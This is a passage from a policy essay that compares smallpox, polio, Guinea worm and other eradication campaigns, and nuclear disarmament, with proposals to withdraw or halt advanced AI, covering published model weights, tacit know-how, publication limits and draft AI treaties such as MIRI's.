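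People on both sides of the debate over destroying the official smallpox samples cite the possibility of undeclared stocks. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after moving to the United States that the programme had produced smallpox virus in large quantities as a weapon. Nobody has shown publicly that any of it survives outside the official collection. If some does, destroying the official samples would not remove it, and researchers might want live smallpox virus to test drugs against an unfamiliar strain. But countries could respond to an attack with existing vaccines whether or not the two repositories kept their samples.

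Henderson thought that destroying the official stocks would set a moral example. Governments could then treat anybody who still had the virus as guilty of a crime against humanity. The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, also calls for final destruction in its commentary *Smallpox eradication*. An example would make possession harder to excuse, but it would hardly deter a government that was already hiding virus. It would mainly affect law-abiding countries, which have already given up their stocks.

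The case for destroying the virus was strongest in the 1990s, when the official collections were its only known source. That case now rests mainly on preventing accidents. The case for keeping the virus has also weakened as vaccines and drugs have improved. Each postponement has been easy to defend because one more year adds little risk, but repeated postponements have kept the virus more than 25 years past the original destruction date.

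### How a published genome changed the question

Scientists sequenced variola's genome in the early 1990s, partly so that they could destroy the virus and still study its genes. They published complete sequences, which are still public. This seemed safe at the time because nobody could recreate the virus from its sequence.

That changed as scientists learned to make DNA to order. They built infectious poliovirus from its sequence in 2002, and other researchers reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus three years later. Poxviruses, the family that includes variola, have much larger genomes, so it was unclear whether they could be made the same way. David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta showed that they could by reconstructing horsepox, a relative of variola that is not known to cause serious disease in people. They reported the work to WHO's committee in 2016 and published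 it in January 2018. WHO's experts had already concluded in 2015 that synthetic biology was increasing the risk of smallpox's return.

Evans's team worked with a company that hoped to turn horsepox into a safer vaccine. Evans also argued that a reconstruction was bound to happen, and that governments would prepare properly only once they accepted that it was possible. Critics, including the biosecurity researchers Gregory Koblentz and Tom Inglesby, answered that safer vaccines already existed and that the paper would make it easier for others to recreate smallpox. Two journals rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* accepted it after a committee reviewed the risks and judged that the benefits outweighed them.

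Both sides were partly right. Experts already expected the reconstruction to work, so they learned little from the announcement. But confirming that something works can spare others doubt and failed attempts, and publishing the details reveals more than an announcement does. Evans expected the work to improve preparation, but that required only that governments learn of the result, and WHO's committee had learned of it more than a year before publication. The episode also exposed a weakness in scientific publishing, since a paper needs only one willing journal, even if others refuse it.

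The horsepox synthesis does not show that anyone could make smallpox, because Evans's laboratory had decades of experience with poxviruses and a genome sequence does not supply those skills. Recreating the virus from old DNA would also take deliberate laboratory work, as Gavi's *Can an ancient virus be brought back to life?* (2026) explained after researchers recovered smallpox DNA from two people buried in Chile about 500 years ago. But the skills are spreading. Think Global Health's *Smallpox Biosecurity in a New Era of Technology*, written in part by members of a smallpox committee at the US National Academies, notes that undergraduates can now study viral genome synthesis, which once occupied Nobel laureates.

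In the Dahlem terms, smallpox has been eradicated, but the means to make the virus are only controlled. Destroying the vials in Atlanta and Koltsovo would remove two possible sources of an accident. The virus's genome would still be public, and like a published AI method, it cannot be recalled.

### Why a return would be more dangerous now

Countries gave up their protection against smallpox when they ended vaccination. Dagens reports that most people under 45 have never had a smallpox vaccine. If R0 is 5, the earlier formula implies that each case infects 1.25 others when three quarters of people are immune, roughly the position in India during the campaign, and five others when nobody is immune. Without intervention, one case would lead to about three cases in the fifth generation, after about ten weeks, in the first population and 3,125 in the second.

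To make the outbreak shrink, containment teams would also have to prevent just over 80% of further infections instead of just over 20%. These figures exaggerate today's danger somewhat, because many older people keep some protection and people would avoid contact once they heard of an outbreak. But Meyer and colleagues point out that air travel has grown and that more people have weakened immune systems. Few doctors now have seen a case, so the first patients might spend days among other people before anyone recognised the disease.

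Smallpox vaccination also protected against mpox, and the loss of that immunity has helped mpox spread. Its spread also depends on sexual networks and contact with animals. From January 2022 to July 2026, countries reported 190,683 confirmed cases and 529 deaths, according to WHO's *Global initiative launched to improve access to mpox vaccines* (2026). Mpox spreads less easily than smallpox and kills far fewer of the people who catch it.

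### Rules, screening and vaccine

WHO forbids anyone to try to produce live virus from variola DNA or to alter the virus genetically. Only the two repositories may hold more than 20% of the genome, and they need WHO's permission for any research with live virus. Miller reports in *7 recommendations on smallpox* that some researchers objected when the committee first proposed letting other laboratories work with fragments up to that size. The limit applies only to physical DNA, because WHO can't restrict a sequence that is already public.

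The rules are recommendations that bind a laboratory only if its government makes them law. Unauthorised production or possession of variola has been a crime in the United States since 2004. Such a law deters people who expect to be caught. Distant monitoring stations could detect the illegal CFC-11 that foam companies released, but a small laboratory making variola would leave no such trace in the air.

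Governments therefore look to the companies that make DNA to order. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and investigate anything suspicious before making the DNA. Many large suppliers have done this since 2009 under a common industry standard, but screening is voluntary in most countries, and a company that skips it saves money. US rules issued in 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but President Trump ordered a revision of the rules in May 2025.

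Screening resembles export controls on nuclear equipment, since it acts on suppliers instead of suppressing knowledge. It can stop careless or poorly connected buyers and alert authorities to others. It depends on all important suppliers taking part, and there are far more of them than there are makers of enriched uranium. Synthesis technology also has large benefits that governments want to keep. According to WHO, members at the advisory committee's 2021 meeting noted that one country had reconstructed the COVID-19 virus from its sequence before reporting its first case, which helped scientists there begin work on tests and vaccines.

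If smallpox returned, countries would go back to finding cases and vaccinating the people around them. In 2019, WHO reported that it held 2.8 million doses of smallpox vaccine in Switzerland and that France, Germany, New Zealand and the United States had pledged another 27 million. National stockpiles bring the world total to an estimated 600–700 million doses, enough for about one person in twelve. WHO's experts consider its share adequate because they would vaccinate only contacts, emergency workers and laboratory staff. But frightened governments may vaccinate many more people, as Yugoslavia did in 1972, when it vaccinated about 18 million in response to an outbreak that infected 175.

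The distribution of vaccine may be a greater weakness than its quantity. Poorer countries had little access to vaccine in the 2022 mpox outbreak, and the world set up a shared mpox stockpile only in August 2026. A fixed stockpile might also fail against an altered virus, so the Think Global Health article calls for countries to be able to make new vaccines and drugs quickly and in many places. This capacity would reduce the harm a recreated virus could do, without requiring anyone to find every person able to make one.

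## Whether AI methods and models could be withdrawn

A campaign to withdraw advanced AI would have several things to remove. Researchers have published many of the ideas behind the technology, as they published the smallpox genome, while companies keep other methods secret and rely on skills their staff have learned by practice. Developers have published the weights of some models but not others, and using any of these methods or models requires chips.

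| | Who has it | Cost of another copy | Could inspectors confirm it was gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | Anyone who has read or saved the papers | Almost nothing | No |
| Unpublished know-how | Perhaps tens of thousands of people, mostly at AI companies | Hiring somebody who has it, or months of practice | No, though they might see that nobody was using it |
| Private weights | The developer and the data centres it rents | A few hours' copying, for someone with access | Only by trusting the developer |
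| Published weights | Anyone who has downloaded them | A download and some disk space | No |
| Chips | Mostly five American companies | A factory costing about $20 billion to make more | Largely, for big clusters |

### How people might partly forget the bomb

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that a common objection to nuclear disarmament, that nobody can uninvent the bomb, is only partly true. Building a bomb takes tacit knowledge, which, like the ability to ride a bicycle, people learn by practice or from someone who already has it, and not from documents. Textbook physics would survive disarmament, but if weapons designers died without training successors, a later government would have to reinvent much of their work.

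Physicists underestimated how much of this skill they would need. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. By 1945 the laboratory had around 3,000 technical staff, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the 1995 argument.

Detailed documents did not make the atomic bomb quick to copy. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the American bomb, but Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb, as Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* These comparisons exaggerate the importance of skill, because both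 countries also had to produce plutonium. Iraq is somewhat better evidence that skill matters. It bought much of the equipment it needed and had a fairly large trained workforce, but after about 15 years it still had no settled design, partly because it lacked people with the right experience.

MacKenzie gives reasons for caution about the argument. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, so a new programme would not spend time wondering whether it could be built. People in related work, such as nuclear power, would keep some of the skills. A group that wanted only a crude bomb might not need most of those skills.

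Another possible objection is the success of the young physicists in the Livermore experiment, but they only had to design a bomb, and they had some help from the experience they were supposed to do without. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing to experienced bomb designers, who calculated the result, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*.

Governments might also preserve the skills on purpose. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* discusses a 2010 paper by Christopher Ford of the Hudson Institute on "weaponless deterrence", the idea that disarmed states could deter one another by being able to rebuild their arsenals. A state that relied on this would want its designers to stay in practice. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one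 part of lasting disarmament, along with unmaking the materials and institutions that support the weapons.

MacKenzie compares tacit knowledge to friction. Losing that knowledge would slow a return to nuclear weapons, perhaps enough for other states to notice in time, but would not prevent it.

### How much of frontier training is tacit

Training a frontier model also takes unpublished skill, for example in choosing data or judging which small experiments will work in a large model. Rivals currently acquire this skill quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several competitors followed within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that one company's breakthrough encourages others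 by showing that it is possible, and MacKenzie makes the same point about the bomb. Methods also spread between countries. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs. Some have moved from OpenAI to smaller firms such as Mistral in France, and the richest companies pay heavily to hire their competitors' staff. California, where several leading developers are based, generally does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a rival. Developers can also train their models on the answers of a rival's model, as Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing with Claude.

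Copying AI methods still takes a lot of work. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they cannot simply look up what works. The developers who copied quickly were also already experts, so their success is weak evidence of what would happen after a halt of 20 or 30 years.

AI systems may soon have much of the skill needed to develop AI themselves. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. But a developer also has to decide what to try, and AI agents did worse at that in a test earlier that year. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours on one chip to turn a small raw model into a useful one. The best agent's models scored 23.2% on average, against 51.1% for the versions the models' own developers released. The developers had more time and hardware,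 so the gap is not entirely due to skill.

Some of the missing skill had not been written down. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, turned people's experience of training models into explicit workflows and rules for agents to follow. With these, one agent's score on a similar task rose from 12.1 to 19.6.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on skill dying with the people who have it, but a model's weights can outlast its makers. *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (2026) uses the term "tacit machine knowledge" for what models absorb from human judgements during training, which a laboratory can distribute through its products. Scher adds that AI systems are trivially easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers. If a model that could do frontier research became public, a lack of skilled people would largely cease to be an obstacle.

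Even without such a model, a halt would probably erode AI skills less than disarmament would erode bomb-making skills. MIRI's draft treaty would let companies keep running existing models, so their engineers would stay in practice at much of the work. A halt meant to end when AI can be built safely would also need researchers who still understand how to train it.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

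A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, block someone who abuses it or switch it off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the company loses all these powers over any downloaded copy. Whoever downloads the model can remove the safety training, connect it to other software and pass it on without telling anybody. The developer can publish a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues note, cannot guarantee that users will adopt it. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a developer can release a closed model later but cannot reverse the release.

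Meta tried to recall a model in 2023. It had offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take them down. The requests removed some links, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

A large model is easy to store but not easy to run. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). If each weight takes up half a byte, the file is 1.4 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model would require the memory of at least 18 H100 chips, which would cost about $560,000 at the 2025 price in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

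Controlling hardware would therefore limit how many copies of a published model people could run, but could not stop everyone from running one. This would help against dangers that need thousands of copies at once, but much less against those that need only a few. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The amount of hardware needed for a given level of capability also falls each year. In August 2025, models that fitted on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from no more than a year earlier.

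Once a dangerous ability appeared in a closed model, governments would have little time to act before an open-weight model had it too. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For skills useful in cyberattacks, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes an estimate of four to seven months by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

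| Ability measured | How far open-weight models trailed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General, October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General, January–May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber, most of 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI, quoted by Clark |
| Cyber, mid-2026 | 4–7 months | AISI, quoted by Clark |
| Cyber, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

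The figures show no clear trend, and they may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Even with the larger gap, a government that waited until a closed model showed a dangerous ability might have less than a year before an open-weight model matched it and a recall became impossible.

The important decision therefore comes before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on biology questions relevant to weapons before releasing the model in August 2025. It scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. But other companies' open-weight models did about as well, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would have done little to keep this ability from anyone who wanted it.

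One company's decision to withhold a model is of limited use if another will release a similar one, but only a few companies can train models near the frontier. Governments could prevent future releases much more easily than they could undo past ones. Some developers are already undecided about open release, and Epoch AI describes Meta as going back and forth. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness that depend on how safe a developer has shown its model to be.

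MIRI's draft treaty would limit how much computation can be used to train a model. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b were each trained with four or five times that much, and the weights of both are already public, so people could keep using them even after the treaty came into force.

### Limits on research and publication

Scher lists possible checks, including registering sensitive research plans in advance, reviewing papers before publication and keeping important algorithms and data from spreading. MIRI's draft treaty would also limit research that makes compliance harder to verify, such as methods for training one model across scattered sites.

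Secrecy has worked best when a small group agreed to it early. In 1940 American physicists began to withhold papers on nuclear fission. They kept back Enrico Fermi's finding that graphite could work in a reactor, while German physicists wrongly rejected graphite and relied on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much difference this made. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

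Later attempts to keep information secret went worse. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government failed, and MacKenzie explains that the case publicised the article and in effect confirmed some of its guesses. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the public shelves of the Los Alamos library. In the 1990s American prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann after his encryption program PGP spread abroad despite export rules. They eventually dropped the case, and by then his supporters had exported the code as a printed book.

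AI resembles these later cases more than fission in 1940. Many of the basic methods are public, and the researchers work for competing companies in rival countries. The leading American developers already keep their newest methods secret for commercial reasons, but competitors often match them within months. A limit on publication alone would therefore mainly slow universities and developers who publish openly. A ban on the research could achieve more, since undiscovered methods can't be leaked, but it would be much harder to verify.

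Either limit would seriously harm science. Outsiders find mistakes in published work, and they can audit open-weight models, run them privately and adapt them to languages that large companies neglect. Research on making AI safe often uses the same methods and models as research on making it more capable, so a reviewer could not always separate the two in advance. MIRI concedes in its draft that the halt it proposes would give up beneficial abilities and create some openings for authoritarian rule.

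Requiring official permission to publish would also restrict free speech, and American courts rarely allow the government to block a publication in advance. It would give reviewers power over a field in which governments and large companies have their own interests. The severity of these problems depends on how much the rules cover. Stopping a handful of companies from publishing the weights of their most dangerous models would affect far fewer people than reviewing every paper on machine learning.

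### What governments could eliminate

Governments could at most control the use of ideas and weights that are already public. They could try to eliminate private weights by having companies delete them, but could not confirm that no copies remained. When South Africa gave up its nuclear bombs, any missing uranium would have left a gap in its records of nuclear material. A stolen copy of a model would leave no such gap, because copying leaves the original intact.

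Know-how can also only be controlled, not eliminated, because people who have it could return to the work, although a halt of several decades might slow them down. Large clusters of AI chips are the part that governments could in principle eliminate, because they are hard to hide and replace. Eliminating them would end most of AI's present uses, so MIRI's draft calls for monitoring the clusters instead.

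Preventing new models from being trained is more practical than eliminating existing ones, since there are no copies to recall. Governments could do this for as long as training required computing clusters large enough to find.

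## How far a few successes can be generalised

People who want a model for AI tend to choose smallpox or the ozone layer, two of the best results that any worldwide campaign has had. Campaigns that fell short get less attention. Of the eight attempts to eradicate a disease in this table, only two have succeeded:

| Disease | Start | Result | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookworm, an intestinal worm | 1909 | Drugs cured people, but those without latrines caught it again | Hundreds of millions infected |
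| Yellow fever | 1915 | Many cities got rid of it, but in the 1930s doctors found that monkeys kept it going in forests | More than 200 confirmed cases in the Americas in 2025 |
| Yaws, a skin and bone infection | 1952, again in 2012 | Cases fell by about 95% by 1964, then rose | Behind schedule for eradication by 2030 |
| Malaria | 1955 | WHO dropped the deadline in 1969 | About 280 million cases in 2024 |
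| Smallpox | 1959 | WHO declared it gone in 1980 | No case since 1978 |
| Guinea worm | 1986 | Unfinished | 10 human cases and 683 animal infections in 2025 |
| Polio | 1988 | Two of three wild types are gone | 52 wild cases in 2025, at least 54 in 2026 by early December |
| Rinderpest, a cattle disease | 1994 | Vets declared it gone in 2011 | No outbreak since 2001 |

The yaws campaign came closer to succeeding than the other three that failed. One injection of long-acting penicillin cures the disease, and teams from WHO and UNICEF treated about 50 million people in 46 countries. But many infected people did not show symptoms until later. When the teams left, rural health services did not look for the remaining cases, and yaws returned in the 1970s. KBC's *WHO warns funding cuts threaten gains against neglected tropical diseases* (2026) reports that the second attempt is behind schedule.

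A campaign that falls short of eradication can still do a lot of good. By June 2026, 63 countries had eliminated at least one neglected tropical disease (a group that includes yaws and Guinea worm), up from 42 at the end of 2020, according to WHO's *Progress against neglected tropical diseases requires sustained action* (2026). But the funding to protect those gains is unreliable. allAfrica (2026) reports that a few donors gave nearly 80% of the international aid for these diseases between 2018 and 2024, and that total resources are 30% below their pre-COVID-19 level.

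### Polio: conflict and the vaccine's own virus

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative hoped to finish by 2000. Wild polio now survives only in Afghanistan and Pakistan, but it is much harder to trace than smallpox because only about one infected person in 200 becomes paralysed. The programme therefore also tests sewage for the virus.

In September 2024 the Taliban stopped vaccinators from going house to house in Afghanistan, so parents had to take their children to mosques and other sites. Afghanistan had reported two polio cases in 2022 and six in 2023, according to VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026). It reported 21 in 2025 and 42 by early November 2026. In Pakistan, cases fell from 74 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, and Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026) puts the total at 12 by 4 December. That cases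 rose in Afghanistan while falling in Pakistan suggests that the ban did real damage. A former UNICEF officer quoted in VOA's *Polio vaccination campaign begins in Afghanistan, as cases surge* (2026) also blames malnutrition and a shortage of women vaccinators.

Pakistan allows home visits, but they are dangerous. Attackers have killed more than 200 polio workers and police guards there since the 1990s, according to The Independent's *Pakistan's polio cases fell by half in 2025*. Militants claim the campaign is a Western plot to sterilise Muslim children. The CIA made such suspicions more believable in 2011 by using a sham hepatitis vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden.

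Another problem is that the oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which vaccinated children pass on to others. The virus soon dies out if most people nearby are immune, but if many are not, it can circulate for months and mutate until it causes paralysis again. In April 2016 countries stopped routine use of the type 2 oral vaccine because wild type 2 had disappeared. But some vaccine-derived type 2 virus was still spreading, and children born afterwards had little protection against it. Health workers fought the resulting outbreaks with more type 2 vaccine, which sometimes started new ones. A more stable version, in use since 2021, has reduced that risk.

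By 7 October 2026 the Democratic Republic of Congo had reported 64 cases of vaccine-derived type 2 polio, compared with seven in all of 2025, according to GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026). Countries worldwide had reported only 40 wild cases by then. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives the current targets as stopping wild polio in 2026 and type 2 vaccine-derived outbreaks by 2028. Pakistan's latest case means the first target will be missed. Even after the last wild case, countries will have to withdraw the rest of the oral vaccine without repeating the outbreaks that followed the removal of its type 2 strain in 2016.

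### Guinea worm: an unexpected host

People catch Guinea worm by drinking water that contains tiny water fleas carrying its larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long emerges through the skin. Sufferers often cool the burning wound in a pond, where the worm releases new larvae. No vaccine or medicine exists. CBS News' *A year after Jimmy Carter's death, the disease he swore to eradicate* describes how the campaign persuaded people to filter their water, stay out of ponds while infected and report cases, often for a reward of $100 or more. Human cases fell from an estimated 3.5 million in 1986 to 10 in 2025.

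When the campaign began, Guinea worm seemed to depend on humans, one of Dowdle's conditions for eradication. But infections in dogs have complicated the work since 2012, according to Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues in *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)*, which counts 664 infected animals in 2024. The country figures in the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) add up to 683 for 2025, including 445 in Cameroon. Chad cut infections in domestic animals by 47% that year, but Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari, une recrudescence des cas* (2026) reports that they are rising again in one province.

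Health workers investigated more than a million rumours of Guinea worm in 2025, about 1,400 for every infection they found in a person or an animal. They cannot relax that effort, because WHO certifies eradication only when every country is free of the worm in both people and animals, and six countries are not yet certified.

### Leaded petrol and chemical weapons

Thomas Midgley, who developed CFCs as refrigerants, had earlier found that adding lead to petrol made engines run more smoothly. Rich countries began to remove the lead in the 1970s, partly because it ruins the catalytic converters that clean exhaust gases. The UN Environment Programme organised a campaign in the remaining countries from 2002, and in July 2021 Algeria became the last to stop selling leaded petrol for road vehicles. No worldwide treaty required this. Innospec, which made nearly all of the additive by the final years,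 prolonged a trade that might have been easy to stop with only one main producer. In 2010 the company admitted bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying the additive.

The campaign ended one use of lead. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel, and people are still exposed to lead from paint, badly recycled batteries and roadside soil. UNICEF estimated in 2020 that about one in three children had harmful levels of lead in their blood.

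The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection. They declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023, 16 years after the treaty's original deadline for most members.

Destroying the declared stockpiles did not end chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, yet international investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. Egypt and North Korea have never joined. Chlorine has so many ordinary uses that no government would agree to abolish it. Inspectors still visit chemical factories, so the result is closer to elimination than to eradication.

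### Testing the features of success

Someone who studies only successful campaigns will find many things they had in common, and any of these can look like the reason they succeeded. This is selection bias. The check is to see whether the failures had the same features. The table applies it to two of them:

| Campaign | Tool that works when people use it properly | Most infectious people or animals easy to find | Result |
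|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Yes | Yes | Success |
| Rinderpest | Yes | Mostly, though one strain caused only mild illness | Success |
| Yaws | Yes | No, many infections were hidden | Failure |
| Malaria | In many regions, but not most of tropical Africa | No, many carriers felt well | Failure |
| Yellow fever | In cities | No, monkeys carried it | Failure |
| Hookworm | Only until people caught it again | No, many carriers felt well | Failure |
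| Polio | Yes | No, few infections cause paralysis | Unfinished |
| Guinea worm | Yes, but it depends on behaviour | In people, less so in animals | Unfinished |

Both successes had an effective tool, but so did the first yaws campaign. An effective tool may be necessary, but it is not enough. The second feature separates the successes from the failures. It is also more accurate than the simpler rule that a disease must have no other host. Rinderpest infected buffalo and other wild animals, but it died out in them once cattle were immune.

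Chance could produce the same pattern. There are 15 ways to choose two campaigns from the six that succeeded or failed, so a meaningless feature found in exactly two of them has a 1 in 15 chance of matching the successes. Testing ten unrelated features of this kind would give about an even chance of at least one match. The better reason to believe the second feature matters is that its mechanism is well understood, since health workers cannot contain an outbreak around a patient they never find.

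### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Treaties provide a much larger sample. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 paper in *PNAS* by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In other fields, including security, human rights and the environment, enforcement was the only feature negotiators could control that showed potential to make treaties more effective. Treaties that worked seemed to do so more by changing what governments regarded as normal than through slow legal processes.

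*Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* takes this as a reason to doubt any vaccine-sharing treaty without a means of enforcement. Hoffman and colleagues probably planned to examine enforcement before they saw the results. *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, a 2016 plan for a similar review, already proposed comparing treaties by how they are enforced, from fines to public criticism.

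The finding on enforcement is uncertain because negotiators do not assign enforcement at random. Governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, so strong enforcement may partly be a sign of commitment rather than a cause of success. The sample also consists of published studies, and researchers have examined only a tiny fraction of the world's more than 250,000 treaties.

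The usual comparison of members with non-members fails when nearly every country joins a treaty, as with the Montreal Protocol. Studies may therefore miss some of the largest successes, because a universal treaty could change behaviour worldwide but leave no non-members for comparison. But past treaties give little reason to expect an ordinary security treaty to match the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with non-members and paid poorer countries to comply.

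### The dispute over analogies for AI

AI is most often compared to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, examines 43 works that use this comparison to advise on AI. Critics of the comparison raise several of the differences Scher lists between nuclear weapons and AI, and add that AI software is harder to detect than uranium.

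Hatz replies that many uses of the analogy do not require close similarity. Nuclear history can supply concepts, as when Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. It can also supply warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear work, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The plan also shows that governments once discussed giving up control of a powerful technology, so similar ideas for AI deserve consideration.

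The warnings are the weakest part of this defence, because if AI is too different for nuclear successes to apply to it, nuclear failures may not apply either. Hatz says that finding out why a nuclear policy would not suit AI is itself a lesson. That is true, but the evidence for such a lesson comes from facts about AI, and history is mainly useful for deciding what to ask.

Writers also draw different lessons about secrecy from the early history of nuclear weapons. Katja Grace found that the physicist Leo Szilard had limited or ambiguous success in keeping fission research secret. Toby Ord points to Soviet spying and concludes that AI developers should not count on secrecy to give them time for safety work. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that secrecy can do harm by damaging deliberation and trust. All three could be right, but a government would still have to decide how much secrecy it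 wanted.

Hatz's sample is also selective, because she left out works that discuss the analogy without making recommendations for AI. This probably excluded some sceptics, so her finding that the analogy is useful rests largely on people who had already chosen to use it.

Comparing several technologies avoids relying too heavily on one history. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He thinks international control similar to that for nuclear technology might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. Low-risk AI could follow the internet's looser model. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he favours genetic engineering as a model and advises caution about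 copying the rules for encryption.

This is more useful than asking whether AI as a whole resembles nuclear weapons. But dangerous AI becomes easier to obtain as algorithms improve, so the right precedent could change while governments are still negotiating. None of Vermeer's four cases ended a danger, so they are better guides to managing AI than to eliminating its risks.

### What a few cases can establish

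A single case can disprove a general claim. The eradication of smallpox disproves the claim that no worldwide campaign can ever remove a danger. Yaws persists despite a cheap and effective cure, so such a cure is not always enough. The end of leaded petrol shows that states can give up a product everywhere without a binding worldwide treaty.

A few cases cannot give a reliable success rate. If the six disease campaigns with a clear result were a random sample, two successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 4% to 78%. But the organisers chose diseases they thought they could beat and learned from one another, so the sample is not random. An estimate of an AI campaign's chance of success would have to rest mostly on other evidence.

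Comparisons within a campaign are often more informative than comparisons between campaigns. Afghanistan and Pakistan faced the same virus in the same years under different rules for vaccinators. DuPont refused to stop making CFCs, then agreed later the same month after new evidence appeared. Such comparisons help to identify a cause, but the lesson applies to AI only if the same cause is present there. Containment worked against smallpox because teams could find the people who were spreading it, so it is a better precedent for controlling large computing clusters than for controlling copied models, which are harder to find.

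## Proposed AI agreements: ending the danger or managing it

Since 2023, researchers have drafted several international agreements on advanced AI. The mildest would require developers to pass safety audits, and the strictest would stop the development of more advanced AI worldwide. Researchers have worked mostly on the limits, and much less on deciding when governments could safely lift them.

### Four kinds of agreement

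*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted by MIRI, is the strictest of the proposed agreements. It defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so the draft restricts the steps towards it. States would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22, for which developers could use only approved methods. States would also cap further training of existing models at 10^23 operations.

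An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Any amendment would need the consent of every council member, while other states could only make suggestions. The council could respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring, calling for sanctions or, as a last resort, recommending sabotage or military strikes. To leave, a state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Members could still use force against it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

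*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold if they passed audits. Government AI safety institutes would test each model during development, and if they found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to stop the work. This would be much less burdensome than a general halt, but it depends on accurate tests. Britain's own institute has said that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. They can also exaggerate a danger, since a model that answers biology questions well may be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

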